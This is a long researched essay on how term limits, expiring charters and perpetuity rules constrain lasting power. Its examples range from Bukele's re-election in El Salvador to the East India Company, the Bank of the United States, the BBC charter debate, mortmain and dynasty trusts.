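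A court depends on others to obey it. When Niger's constitutional court rejected President Mamadou Tandja's plan for a referendum in 2009, Tandja dissolved the court, appointed new judges and held the referendum. A military coup removed him the next year. Presidents can also shape a court long before they need it. Bolivians elect the judges of their constitutional court, but only from candidates approved by two-thirds of the legislature, which President Evo Morales's party dominated. In 2016, voters narrowly refused to let Morales run again. Although the term limit appeared in four articles of the constitution, the court abolished it in 2017 on the grounds that its drafters had not really wanted it.

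International courts are harder for one president to control than national ones. The Caribbean Court of Justice, the highest court of appeal for Guyana, upheld that country's presidential term limit in 2018 after a local court had struck it down. Judges in Bolivia, Honduras and Nicaragua had relied on the claim that term limits violate a human right to take part in politics. Versteeg and colleagues suggested that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights could reject this claim. The court did so in 2021, advising that presidents have no human right to unlimited re-election, but its opinion did not remove anyone from office.

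National courts can still enforce limits on time in office, as Senegal's constitutional council did in 2024. President Macky Sall, who had defeated Wade with a promise to respect term limits, postponed the election to choose his successor. The council overruled the postponement, voters chose a new president in March, and Sall left in April.

### Public resistance

Fifteen of the 40 attempts to amend a constitution failed. Colombia's court stopped one, and the presidents' own parties stopped two, in Zambia and Nigeria. The other 12 failed because of unexpected resistance. In four of those 12 cases, the president gave up quickly after seeing that the proposal was unpopular. In the other eight, the president pressed on, often by harassing opponents, and caused serious unrest.

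An attempt to change a term limit is a good occasion for protest because it is easy to understand, happens on a known date, and gives groups that otherwise disagree a shared demand. The attempt can also reveal hidden discontent. People who live under a repressive government may tell pollsters that they support it because they are afraid or because they think others support it, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. A small protest can show them how many others are also unhappy with the government, and it may surprise a president who trusted the polls.

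In 2017, Paraguay's president, Horacio Cartes, seemed certain to win an amendment allowing him to run again. His party had majorities in both chambers, and supporters of two former presidents backed the amendment because it would let those men run again too. After the Senate approved it, protesters set fire to part of the Congress building, and one protester died. Opposition politicians, journalists' associations and the Catholic Church had also opposed the amendment, and Cartes announced in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción that he would not run. In Malawi, students, churches, foreign donors and members of Muluzi's own party opposed the changes that would have let him stay in office. Business leaders did too, hoping for a better chance at government contracts under a new president.

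These cases show how some attempts failed, but not how often protest works. In 2008 Cameroon's security forces killed dozens of people during riots partly over Paul Biya's plan to abolish the limit, and Biya still got it abolished. Nkurunziza survived mass protests and an attempted coup in Burundi. Protesters seldom win alone. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated against Blaise Compaoré in Burkina Faso in 2014 and burned the parliament building, but he resigned when the army forced him to. In Bolivia, Morales used the 2017 ruling to run again in 2019, then resigned after weeks of protest over the vote count and after the head of the armed forces urged him to go.

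Resistance therefore seems to work best when it persuades people inside the government to change sides. A broad coalition helps, because a president can dismiss a rival party's march more easily than objections from bishops, employers and the president's own legislators. Relying on the army is much riskier, because officers who remove one president may not hand power to an elected successor.

### El Salvador

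El Salvador had one of the stricter limits. Its constitution barred presidents from serving consecutive terms, and people who promoted re-election could lose their rights as citizens. Nayib Bukele, who took office in 2019, got past the limit by combining several of the routes described above.

Bukele's party took the decisive step in 2021, three years before his first term ended. After winning a supermajority in the legislature, it replaced the judges of the constitutional court and the attorney general. Colón and Ramazzini describe the removals as illegal in *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition* (2026). In September 2021, the new judges ruled that a president could be re-elected "for one term only", according to *El Salvador’s ruling party clears the way for Bukele’s 3rd term* (ABC News, 2026). Bukele won a second term in February 2024 with nearly 85% of the valid votes.

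The ruling allowed only one more term, so on 31 July 2025 the legislature voted to abolish the limit by constitutional amendment, with 57 of its 60 members in favour. It passed and ratified the changes without debate, according to *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025), a report by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that monitors democracy. The amendments also lengthened presidential terms from five years to six and abolished run-off elections, so a candidate can now win without a majority. They cut Bukele's second term from five years to three, which moved the next election from 2029 to 28 February 2027.

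Bukele filed his candidacy for the 2027 election in November 2026, as García (2026) reported in *Haremos historia, otra vez*. The electoral tribunal has made his candidacy official, according to Pérez's *Tribunal Supremo Electoral oficializa candidatura de Nayib Bukele para elecciones de 2027*. If Bukele wins and completes the term, he will have been in power for 14 years.

El Salvador had no broad resistance like the one that stopped Cartes, most likely because Bukele is popular. Official figures show that murders fell from 6,656 in 2015 to 82 in 2025, and many Salvadorans credit his security policies, under which the state has imprisoned more than 90,000 people. A poll in June 2026 put his approval at 80.5%. The same poll found that most Salvadorans think criticizing the government can have consequences, so his true approval may be lower, though probably not low enough to cost him an election.

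Bukele defends the change by saying 90% of developed countries let their heads of government be re-elected indefinitely. Many of those countries have parliamentary systems, in which the legislature can remove a prime minister at any time. A president with a fixed term has no such check, and Bukele's party controls the legislature in any case.

A more serious defense is that most voters want him to stay. A president with 80% support is not yet entrenched by the test of a fresh vote, but he may become entrenched before his support falls. His party has cut the number of legislative seats and municipalities in ways that favored it, and the state has refused to pay opposition parties their public funding. A party insider, who is also a relative of the legislature's president, now heads the electoral tribunal. By August 2026 only two opposition parties had put forward presidential candidates, and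 together they could expect less than 3% of the vote. If Salvadorans change their minds in 2030, they may no longer be able to remove him, whereas a term limit would have required him to leave while they still could.

### Making a limit harder to evade

Careful drafting can close some of these routes. A constitution can state that every term counts, including partial terms, terms under an earlier constitution and terms that began without a popular vote. Such a rule would have defeated Nkurunziza's argument and made Morales's first argument much harder to make. A constitution can also bar spouses and close relatives from succeeding a president, as Guatemala's does.

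Ginsburg and colleagues point to a rule in Bolivia's 1880 constitution under which a change to the presidential term could benefit only later presidents. Such a rule lets a country extend a limit that is too short without giving the sitting president a personal reason to seek the change. A determined president could try to repeal the rule first, but would then have to campaign twice for an obviously selfish purpose.

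Making the limit harder to amend helps only up to a point, and a very rigid rule can turn a dispute over one president's future into a constitutional crisis. Rwanda required a referendum as well as a three-fourths vote in parliament, and Kagame easily won both. Niger's constitution forbade any amendment of the limit, so Tandja replaced the constitution. Honduras barred from public office anyone who proposed changing its limit. In 2009 its army removed President Manuel Zelaya for planning a referendum that opponents saw as a first step toward re-election, and in 2015 its supreme court abolished the limit anyway.

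The judges who enforce a term limit are an obvious first target for leaders who want to stay in power, so their appointments need as much protection as the limit itself. A constitution can stagger judges' terms and require support from more than one party to appoint or remove them, though a party that wins a supermajority alone can still overcome the second safeguard. In El Salvador, the time to defend the limit was 2021, when the legislature dismissed the judges. Opposition groups elsewhere would do well to treat a similar purge as the start of an attempt to stay in power, even if the president's term has years left.

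Presidents may also leave more willingly if they have something to look forward to. The Ibrahim Prize, for example, rewards African leaders who govern well and serve only the time their constitutions allow. Ginsburg and colleagues considered such rewards alongside shorter terms, weaker presidencies and electoral handicaps for incumbents. They concluded that none of these alternatives was likely to replace a term limit, whose great advantage is that everyone can tell when a president has broken it.

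## Granting charters that run out

A time-limited charter ends an organization's legal existence, its privileges or both on a set date, whereas a term limit only removes an officeholder. Legal existence lets an organization own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Privileges are additional rights, such as a monopoly or the right to hold the government's money. A company that loses only its monopoly can keep trading, but with competitors. One that loses its legal existence has to pay its debts and share out what is left.

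### How an end date changes the bargaining

Suppose a trading company earns £1 million a year with a monopoly and would earn £200,000 without one. If the monopoly is permanent, a government that wants better terms has to pass a new law over the objections of the company's friends, and may owe the company compensation. If the monopoly is about to expire, the company stands to lose £800,000 a year, so it should be willing to give up almost that much to renew. The government's bargaining position is weaker if it owes the company money or has nobody else to do the work, because then it also loses if the talks fail.

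### The East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company, a group of London merchants, on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia for 15 years. James I made the grant indefinite in 1609 but kept the right to cancel it on three years' notice. In 1698 Parliament needed money and offered the trade to whoever would lend the most. The Company offered £700,000 at 4% interest, but a rival group offered £2 million at 8% and won. The two companies completed their merger in 1709.

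For most of the next century the Company bought renewals of its charter with cash and cheap loans, but in the nineteenth century it had to give up powers to get them.

| Year | What the Company gave up or paid | What it kept or received |
|---|---|---|
| 1708 | An interest-free loan of £1.2 million | The monopoly until at least 1726 |
| 1730 | £200,000, and a cut from 5% to 4% in the interest on the government's debt to it | The monopoly until at least 1766 |
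| 1744 | A loan of £1 million at 3% | The monopoly until at least 1780 |
| 1793 | A promise of £500,000 a year, which it mostly failed to pay | The monopoly, with some cargo space for private traders, and its Indian territories for 20 years |
| 1813 | Its monopoly of trade with India, except in tea | The China trade and the government of its territories for 20 years |
| 1833 | Its China monopoly and all its other commercial business | The government of India for 20 years, and a guaranteed dividend |
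| 1853 | Control of appointments to the Indian civil service, and a third of the seats on its board | The government of India until Parliament decided otherwise |

Under the earlier acts, Parliament could end the monopoly after the date shown, but only if it gave three years' notice and repaid what the government owed the Company. Each loan therefore gave the Company more time and made it more expensive to remove. The 1730 act let the Company continue as a corporation after its monopoly ended, so only its privileges were at risk.

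By 1813 the Company was weaker and its opponents were better organized. Its wars in India had left it deep in debt. Napoleon's blockade had closed much of Europe to merchants in Liverpool, Glasgow and Bristol, who petitioned for access to India. They had known for years when the decision would come, so they could prepare for it. Unlike many beneficiaries of an expiring law, the Company faced rivals who had as much at stake as its shareholders did.

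The 1833 act compensated the shareholders well for what they lost. It guaranteed them 10.5% a year on £6 million of stock, or £630,000, charged to the revenues of India. Indian taxpayers therefore had to pay for a deal that Parliament and the Company had negotiated without them. Anyone designing a renewal should ask who will pay for it and whether those people have a vote on it.

The 1853 act set no new end date. In 1858, after the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown, and the Company continued until 1874 only to pay dividends. Parliament had also acted without waiting for an expiry date in 1773, when it imposed new controls as the Company needed a £1.4 million rescue loan. The fixed dates helped Parliament take back powers in stages, but financial trouble and war also gave it opportunities to do so.

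### The Bank of the United States

Congress chartered the first Bank of the United States in 1791 for 20 years. Private investors could buy four-fifths of the shares, and the federal government took the rest. The Bank held the government's deposits, lent it money and issued notes that people accepted across the country. It also restrained state-chartered banks. It could demand gold or silver for any of their notes it received, so a state bank that issued too many risked running out of coin.

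Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin wanted Congress to renew the charter of the First Bank of the United States. Some opponents believed Congress had no constitutional power to create a bank, and others disliked that foreigners owned about 70% of the shares, although those shareholders could not vote from abroad. Many state banks wanted the federal deposits. In January 1811 the House shelved the renewal bill by 65 votes to 64. The Senate tied at 17 to 17 in February, and Vice President George Clinton broke the tie against the Bank, which closed in March.

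The United States went to war with Britain the next year. The number of state banks grew from 88 in 1811 to more than 200 by 1815, and in 1814 most of those outside New England stopped exchanging their notes for coin. Gallatin later argued that a renewed Bank might have prevented this, though the war would have strained any banking system. President James Madison signed a charter for a second Bank in 1816. He had called the first one unconstitutional in 1791, but now held that the nation had accepted it over 20 years of use. This resembled his earlier argument to Jefferson that silence could amount to consent.

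The second Bank of the United States paid the government $1.5 million for a charter that ran until March 1836. Its president, Nicholas Biddle, applied for renewal in January 1832, four years early. Henry Clay, who was running for president against Andrew Jackson, had encouraged him, expecting Jackson either to sign a renewal bill or to lose votes by refusing. The bill proposed extending the charter by 15 years in return for $200,000 a year. It passed the Senate 28 to 20 and the House 107 to 85.

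Jackson vetoed the recharter bill in July. He argued that the Bank was unconstitutional and that it enriched wealthy and foreign investors at the public's expense. He also objected that the Bank would pay only $3 million, in 15 annual installments of $200,000, for a privilege he valued at $17 million. The Senate failed to override the veto, and Jackson easily won re-election.

In October 1833, before the charter ran out, Jackson's Treasury began placing new federal deposits in selected state banks while it spent the money it still had in Biddle's. Biddle cut back lending, partly because the Bank was losing deposits and might soon have to close, and partly to pressure Congress. In January 1834 he wrote privately that only evidence of suffering around the country would have any effect there. Businesses failed, and some merchants who had supported the Bank turned against the cutback. In April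 the House voted 134 to 82 against renewing the charter. Biddle eased credit later that year, but the cutback had given his opponents a vivid example of the power they had warned about.

Two weeks before the federal charter expired, Pennsylvania gave the Bank a new one for 30 years. In return, the Bank promised the state a $2 million bonus and more money for schools and transport. It kept its president and private shareholders but lost its federal role. Biddle then speculated heavily in cotton. The Bank stopped paying out coin in 1837, as most other banks did, and again in 1839. It failed in 1841, and its shareholders lost nearly everything.

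### What expiry achieved and what it cost

The expiry date let Jackson end the Bank's federal role with a veto alone. Both chambers had just voted to renew the charter, so a bill to repeal a permanent one would have had no chance in 1832. One officeholder defeated a majority of Congress, which is hard to defend as democratic. But voters then re-elected him, and the next House also opposed renewal.

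The charter's expiry also drew the Bank into politics. It lent money to members of Congress and newspaper editors, and it paid for pamphlets in its own defense. It also employed Senator Daniel Webster, one of its leading supporters, as a lawyer, and in December 1833 he reminded Biddle that his retainer was overdue for renewal. With a permanent charter, Biddle would have had less reason to buy political support or restrict credit, though the Bank would still not have been harmless.

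Economic historians disagree about whether the Bank's end made the economy unstable. Prices and land sales rose rapidly after 1834, and the number of banks grew from about 330 in 1830 to nearly 800 in 1837. In May 1837 banks across the country stopped exchanging notes for coin, and a long depression began two years later. The banking historian Bray Hammond was among those who blamed Jackson for removing the main restraint on state banks.

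Peter Temin challenged this account in *The Jacksonian Economy* (1969). If reckless state banks had caused the boom, they should have held less coin for each dollar they owed, but that ratio hardly changed. Temin concluded that the money supply grew because silver flowed in from abroad. He traced the panic largely to Britain, where the Bank of England raised interest rates and the price of cotton fell. In 2002 Peter Rousseau put more of the blame on American policy, arguing that federal payments to the states and a rule that buyers of public land must pay in coin had drained New York's banks shortly before the panic. Jackson's government adopted both policies in 1836, and neither followed automatically from the end of the charter.

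Temin's evidence makes the charter's expiry a poor explanation for the boom. More clearly, the expiry left the country without an institution that could move federal money smoothly and keep state banknotes close to their face value. The charter gave the Bank two years to settle its own affairs, but Congress had named no public successor to take over these functions.

When Congress created the Federal Reserve, the present U.S. central bank, in 1913, it gave the regional Reserve Banks 20-year charters. In 1927 it removed the time limit, allowing them to continue unless Congress dissolved them. The original charters would have run out in 1934, during the Great Depression.

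### How corporations came to live forever

The second Bank kept operating after its federal charter expired because a state was willing to sell it another. Business corporations later avoided expiry in similar ways, on a much larger scale.

Early American legislatures usually created each corporation by a separate act, and many of these acts limited the corporation's life, capital and activities. In 1785, for example, Massachusetts let the owners of a new bridge over the Charles River collect tolls for 40 years. The state extended the term to 70 years in 1792, when it authorized a competing bridge. An 1811 New York law let manufacturers of certain products incorporate without a separate act, but only for 20 years and with no more than $100,000 of capital.

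Time limits became more useful in 1819, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* that a charter was a contract that a state could not rewrite on its own. A state that had granted a perpetual charter might then have no lawful way to change it. Legislators responded by reserving a right to amend or repeal new charters. This let them intervene at any time but, unlike an expiry date, did not force them to review each charter.

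Separate charters also encouraged corruption. Legislators chose who could incorporate and on what terms, so applicants had reason to bribe them, both for the first charter and at each renewal. Reformers, many of them Jackson's supporters, wanted general incorporation laws, under which anyone who met fixed conditions and filed the right papers could form a corporation. Connecticut passed a broad one in 1837, and New York's 1846 constitution required general laws for most corporations. Other states followed over the next few decades.

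General incorporation removed the legislature's power to play favorites, but it also meant that legislators no longer had an occasion to ask whether a particular corporation still deserved to exist. A 20-year limit does little when the owners can form a new corporation the next day and transfer the business to it.

Competition between states weakened the remaining limits on charters. A corporation could take its charter from one state and do business in others. In the late 1880s and 1890s New Jersey loosened its rules and earned large sums in fees from companies that operated mainly elsewhere. Delaware passed a similar law in 1899, and companies turned there when New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913. A state that insisted on short corporate lives would have lost fees, and few companies would have ended sooner as a result. Founders of long-lasting trusts have since sought out permissive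 states in the same way. Delaware now gives a corporation perpetual existence unless its founders choose an end date. This is the usual rule elsewhere too, so a company continues until someone dissolves it, even if AI systems make its decisions.

An expiry date is therefore most effective when no other government can replace what the organization would lose. Parliament could open the India trade because it controlled who in Britain could take part. Pennsylvania could let the Bank continue under a state charter but had no power to restore its federal deposits.

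### The BBC and the case against expiry

The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, depends on the UK government alone for its royal charter, which gives it legal existence and defines its purposes. Ministers renegotiate the terms about once a decade. The current charter expires on 31 December 2027, according to *Britain's Story*, the government consultation paper that opened the latest review.

In March 2026, Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, proposed ending the "bizarre situation" in which the BBC ceases to exist if a new charter is late (Nandy, 2026, *Culture Secretary speech at Society of Editors conference 2026*). The government and the BBC would still negotiate its terms, structure and funding every few years. Nandy compared the BBC to the National Health Service, which does not have to win a new right to exist every decade.

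The main argument for the change is independence. BBC journalists report on the ministers who decide whether their employer survives. Even if no minister threatens them, editors may avoid trouble as the charter's end date approaches. In its response to the consultation, the BBC called the arrangement an "existential threat" and warned that the country could lose its broadcaster through government "inaction or apathy", as Eastern Eye reported. Its chair, Samir Shah, has complained of "almost perpetual" government scrutiny.

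The BBC says the expiry of its charter also costs it money, because it loses discounts on longer contracts. But Screen Daily reports that the BBC conceded it has no "innate right to exist" and accepted that any decision on its future should have a public mandate and face scrutiny in Parliament.

Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, questioned how much a permanent charter would change. In the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), recorded in July, he pointed out that the BBC could not exist without funding, which governments would still control. Nandy agreed that there was no practical difference, except that the BBC's right to exist would no longer come into question every ten years. She accepted that a future government could still do it enormous damage, which she called the nature of democracy.

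The Media Reform Coalition, which campaigns for more democratic control of the media, argues in *A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control* (2026) that ministers would keep their influence under a permanent charter through funding and appointments, and that a hostile government could pass a law to override it. Ministers have already put pressure on the BBC's finances without letting its charter lapse. Nandy told the committee that the licence fee, which households must pay to watch television, had been frozen more often than not over about 15 years. The BBC also has to pay for free licences for some people over 75.

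The risk of an accidental lapse is probably small, because governments have renewed or replaced the BBC's charter every time since 1927. Removing the risk would give the BBC and its suppliers some security, and the government would lose little of its bargaining power. It would not give the BBC much independence. Parliament left the East India Company without an end date in 1853 and took away its remaining powers five years later.

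The Liberal Democrats proposed in *Lib Dems call for permanent BBC charter* (2026) that only a two-thirds majority in Parliament should be able to overturn the charter, to protect the BBC from a future government led by the right-wing party Reform UK. Such a rule might embarrass a hostile government, but it would be hard to enforce because one British Parliament cannot normally bind the next. For example, a 2011 law required a two-thirds vote in the House of Commons for most early elections, but in 2019 Parliament got around it by passing a new law with a simple majority.

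The argument for keeping an end date is that it holds the BBC accountable. People must pay the licence fee even if they never watch the BBC's own programs, and a review with serious consequences forces the BBC to explain what they get for the money. Nandy offered other forms of accountability in exchange for permanence. She wanted the BBC to show licence payers how it spends their money, let people outside London commission more programs, and give its staff seats on the board. She also wanted to end most political appointments to the board, though the government would still choose the chair so that somebody answered to Parliament. The UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026), a report by a committee of MPs, also calls for an end to political appointments.

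These changes address independence more directly than a permanent charter does, because the people who run the BBC make decisions every week, while a charter comes up for renewal once a decade. The Media Reform Coalition objected that the March speech did not cover how the public would hold the BBC to account, and that Nandy announced the permanent charter barely a week after the public consultation closed, even though the consultation paper had not proposed it.

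The public seems to favor a permanent charter for the BBC. In a Survation poll, only 13% wanted a debate about the broadcaster's future every decade, according to PoliticsHome's *Public supports permanent BBC charter, poll finds*. Reform voters were the least supportive group, but they still backed a permanent charter by 36% to 21%.

The proposal was not yet law or settled policy in early December 2026. Nandy had told the House of Commons in April that it needed Parliament's approval, according to a transcript published by Westminster Brief. Officials told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that they aimed to finish a white paper, the document setting out the government's plans, by the end of 2026. Parliament would then debate a draft charter, and the process had to finish by the end of 2027.

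The white paper had still not appeared, and the debate had shifted to funding. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who took office in July, told MPs on 30 November that the government had not decided how to fund the BBC (Hibbs, 2026, *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*). Ministers were reportedly considering making subscribers to Netflix and other streaming services pay the licence fee, and more than 600,000 people had signed a petition against the idea. By 4 December a levy on every household was reportedly under consideration again, although Nandy had ruled out a new household tax in July (Timson, 2026, *Can Andy Burnham solve the BBC’s funding fix?*).

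If the new charter separates the BBC's existence from its terms, its drafters will need a default rule for when talks on new terms fail. If funding stopped, the BBC would exist in law but have no money, so failed talks would still threaten its survival. If the old terms continued indefinitely, whichever side preferred them could refuse to negotiate. The drafters could instead extend the old terms for a year or two and raise the fee with inflation, which would keep the BBC running while giving both sides a reason to settle.

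## Limiting wealth held in perpetuity

Most corporations and charities no longer have an end date, so lawmakers who worry about permanent concentrations of wealth have to limit the property instead. They have restricted what perpetual institutions may acquire, how long a dead owner's instructions can bind property, and how slowly a charitable fund may spend. Some of these limits are more than 700 years old, and owners have found lawful ways around most of them.

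### Why an owner that never dies accumulates

A family fortune tends to shrink or split in every generation. The state taxes it when the owner dies, the heirs divide what remains, and some of them sell. In medieval England, a landholder's lord collected a payment when an heir took over. If the heir was a child, the lord kept the income from the land until the child grew up, and if there was no heir, he took the land back. A monastery didn't die, so its land never had to be inherited, and a lord whose tenant gave it land lost these benefits for good. Church law also discouraged monasteries from selling. Perpetual corporations can also hold wealth without ever passing it to heirs, as could a fund controlled by an AI system.

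The advantage compounds. Suppose three funds each start with $1 million and earn 5% a year for a century.

| What the fund does | Value after 100 years |
|---|---|
| Reinvests everything | $131.5 million |
| Reinvests everything, but loses 47% to tax every 25 years | $10.4 million |
| Pays out 5% a year | $1 million |

The first two figures come from the trust lawyer Richard Nenno, and 47% was then the top US tax rate on inherited wealth. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, quote his calculation but doubt its assumptions. The third fund gives away $5 million over the century and never grows. If the funds earned 7%, the third would have 2% a year left to reinvest and would reach $7.2 million. A payout rule therefore slows accumulation but doesn't necessarily stop it.

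Real funds rarely grow as much as projected. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young craftsmen at 5% interest, and calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 in a century. Boston's reached about £80,000 ($391,000), and Philadelphia's much less. Some borrowers failed to repay, and fewer people wanted the loans as factories replaced apprenticeships.

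### Mortmain

Lawyers called land held by the Church "mortmain", or dead hand, because religious houses could not pass it on. The 1217 version of Magna Carta restricted gifts of land to them, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mortmain*. In 1279 Edward I banned religious houses from acquiring land by any means. Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279* describes the ban's aim as keeping land away from "immortal institutions" that the state could not control or tax.

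The statute relied on the lords who stood to lose from such gifts to enforce it. If a tenant gave land to a monastery, the tenant's lord could seize it within a year. If he did nothing, the next lord up had six months to do so, and the king could take it if every lord failed to act. A monastery therefore could not protect a gift by bribing or befriending only the tenant's lord. In 1290 another statute let free tenants sell land without their lord's permission, but it kept the ban on transfers to the Church.

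People soon tried to evade the ban. A monastery would sue for land and the owner would deliberately lose the case, so that the land changed hands by court order rather than by gift. In 1285 Parliament required juries to check whether the monastery had a genuine claim. Some tenants put up the crosses of the Templars and Hospitallers, two military religious orders, to claim the orders' exemption from feudal dues. Parliament banned this practice too.

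Two other routes around the ban lasted longer. From about 1280 the king granted licenses that exempted particular gifts, usually after a local inquiry into what he and others would lose. Landowners could also transfer land to friends who held it "to the use of" a monastery, an early form of trust. The friends legally owned the land and the monastery received the income. Parliament closed this route only in 1391, when it also extended the ban to towns and guilds.

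Historians are cautious about how much the statutes achieved. In *The Impact of Mortmain Legislation on the Church* (2012), Sandra Raban warns that the license records support only rudimentary statistics on the Church's gains. Clerks had no standard form in the early years, so anyone counting licenses has to make arbitrary decisions. She also questions whether the Church was acquiring land on a threatening scale before 1279. Donors' tastes in religious giving later changed and the economy worsened, either of which could have reduced gifts of land without any statute.

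The licenses turned the ban into something closer to a fee. Kings increasingly used them to raise money, though that was not their original purpose, and this gave the Crown a reason to keep approving gifts. The monasteries kept most of their land until Henry VIII confiscated it between 1536 and 1540.

### The rule against perpetuities

Families also tried to keep property together forever by specifying who would inherit in each generation. English judges limited this from the seventeenth century with the rule against perpetuities. A gift vests when it belongs to a known person and no condition remains to be met. Under the rule, a gift must be certain either to vest or to fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the gift took effect (a "life in being").

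Suppose a woman leaves money in trust to pay an income to her living grandson, Daniel, for life, and then to divide the money among his children. This gift is valid because Daniel is a life in being, and all his children will be known when he dies or within months afterward, well before the 21 years run out.

Suppose a man who dies in 2026 leaves a fund to his son Henry for life, then to Henry's widow for life, and then to whichever of Henry's descendants are alive when she dies. Henry is married, but he might divorce and in 2060 marry a woman born in 2030, who was not a life in being. If everyone alive in 2026 whose life could affect the gift to the descendants had died by 2090, that gift would have to vest by 2111. But it would not vest until Henry's widow died, which could be as late as 2115. Because the traditional rule invalidates any gift that could vest too late, the gift to the descendants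 is void from the start, even if Henry stays with his first wife until he dies.

The rule sets its time limit by human lives because donors cannot foresee the needs of later generations. Arthur Hobhouse, an English lawyer whom Sitkoff and Schanzenbach quote, argued in 1871 that people can judge better than any general law what the relatives they know will need, but that events defeat even the wisest judgment about those not yet born. The extra 21 years let a donor provide for the children of people he knew until they came of age. Jefferson had used the same principle to limit laws and debts to 19 years, but he based his limit on average lifespans, while the judges based theirs on the lives of particular people.

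This time limit is easy to extend. A donor can tie it to the lives of people who have nothing to do with the gift, such as a dozen healthy babies from long-lived families, and the trust can then last about a century. English lawyers used the descendants of Queen Victoria in the same way. American lawyers also added clauses that save a trust if it accidentally breaks the rule. From the 1950s, many states softened the rule by waiting to see whether a gift actually vested in time, and a model law of 1986 set the wait at 90 years. Until then, reformers had argued about how to apply the limit, not about whether to have one.

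### How American states gave up the rule

Before 1986, a wealthy woman could leave a fund to her daughter for life, then to her granddaughter for life, and finally to her great-grandchildren. No estate tax was due when the daughter or granddaughter died, because neither owned anything she could leave to others. In 1986 Congress imposed a tax on transfers that skip a generation, but exempted the first $1 million from each donor. The exemption has since risen to $15 million. Congress set no limit on how long the exempt money could stay in trust, because it expected the states' perpetuities rules to end the trust eventually. In a state without such a rule, the money and all its growth could escape the tax forever.

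Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had already abolished the rule against perpetuities for other reasons. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2006) found in *Perpetuities or Taxes* that abolition brought states no extra trust business before the generation-skipping transfer tax of 1986. Donors apparently cared more about avoiding tax than about controlling their distant descendants.

Delaware abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts in 1995, and the official summary of the bill said that the three states that had already done so had a "competitive advantage". Other states followed, often at the request of their banks. The stated purpose of New Jersey's bill was to let local banks offer the same "dynasty trusts" as banks elsewhere. Utah and Wyoming kept a limit in name but set it at 1,000 years. By the end of 2004, 20 states allowed perpetual trusts, and Sitkoff's *Perpetuities, Taxes, and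 Asset Protection* later put the number at nearly half the states. Their legislatures had hardly debated whether the rule still served a purpose.

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach estimated how much money moved by using the annual reports that banks and trust companies file with federal regulators, which list the trust assets held in each state. They compared changes in states that abolished the rule with changes in states that kept it, from 1985 to 2003 (the difference-in-differences method). On average, abolition raised a state's trust assets by about $6 billion (the average state had $19 billion in 2003) and its average account by about $200,000. Seventeen states abolished the rule in that period, which implies that about $100 billion moved (17 × $6 billion), or a tenth of all the trust money reported.

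The total is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from $11 billion to $200 billion. Bank mergers could also have distorted it. When a bank buys another in a different state, it may report all its trusts at its own headquarters, so money appears to move between states when only the reporting has changed. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach dropped the data most affected by one such merger and checked the average account size, which a merger should change much less, and the main result held. They could not tell whether the money came from new trusts or existing ones. Their data also left out trustees that do not report to federal regulators, so the true total may be higher.

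Abolishing the rule against perpetuities brought measurable new trust business only to states that did not tax the income of trusts set up by people from other states. Illinois, which did not tax them, abolished the rule in 1998, and its average trust account grew from $1.4 million to nearly $2.5 million in two years. Wisconsin had abolished the rule decades earlier but taxed these trusts for most of the period, and its accounts did not keep pace. The states that gained business collected no income tax on it and charged no fee for creating a trust. The money went to local trustees and lawyers, the groups that had lobbied for abolition. Trustees could earn perhaps $1 billion a year in commissions on $100 billion in trust assets.

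A perpetual trust can let each generation decide whether to continue it or take the money, so descendants need not remain under a dead ancestor's control. Standard forms include such a clause. But the law does not require one, and trust lawyers told Sitkoff and Schanzenbach about clients who leave it out because they want permanent control.

### When owners can choose their jurisdiction

A New Yorker can set up a perpetual trust without leaving the state. A lawyer can write that South Dakota law governs the trust, name a South Dakota bank as trustee and transfer the investments there. New York's rule against perpetual trusts is still law, but for wealthy families it has become what Sitkoff and Schanzenbach call "a mere transaction cost".

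A limit fails when owners can move their property to another jurisdiction. Medieval monasteries could not move their English land out of the king's jurisdiction, but owners of shares and bonds can move them in a day. Anyone limiting mobile wealth has to set the limit at a level of government that owners cannot easily leave or, as with charters, attach it to a benefit that only one government can give.

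Congress could end the tax exemption for perpetual trusts after a fixed number of years, wherever the trust is. This would remove the main reason for creating such trusts, and no state would have to act. It would not bring back the rule against perpetuities. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach find it hard to imagine any interest group lobbying for the rule's return, since most of the people it would protect are not yet born.

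### Foundations that must spend, and foundations that close

Charities can hold money forever even where the rule against perpetuities survives, because the law treats a lasting public benefit as a good reason for a lasting trust. In the 1960s, critics complained that donors took a tax deduction at once while their foundations gave little to charity. Congress responded with the Tax Reform Act of 1969, which required private foundations, mostly funded by one person, family or company, to pay out a minimum amount each year. The Senate Finance Committee had also approved a 40-year limit on these foundations' tax exemption, but the full Senate removed it.

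The minimum is now 5% of the value of a foundation's investments. Grants and reasonable running costs both count toward it. A foundation that pays out too little owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and 100% if it still fails to make up the shortfall. A foundation can, however, meet the minimum by giving to a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants, and the law sets no deadline for that fund to pass the money on. University endowments do not have to meet the minimum.

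Some donors have gone further and set a closing date. In 1928 Julius Rosenwald, who led the retailer Sears, Roebuck, asked his trustees to spend his whole fund within 25 years of his death. He said times were changing too fast to predict what future generations would need, and that those generations should provide for their own charities, the news agency JTA reported. Franklin's loans for apprentices who no longer existed are an example of what he feared. In 1929 Rosenwald attacked permanent endowments in a popular magazine and an intellectual one, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade*. The banker Felix Warburg agreed, and added that donors who give during their lifetimes can make sure their plans are followed (JTA's *Warburg and Percy Straus Advocate Elasticity in Welfare Foundations* (1929)).

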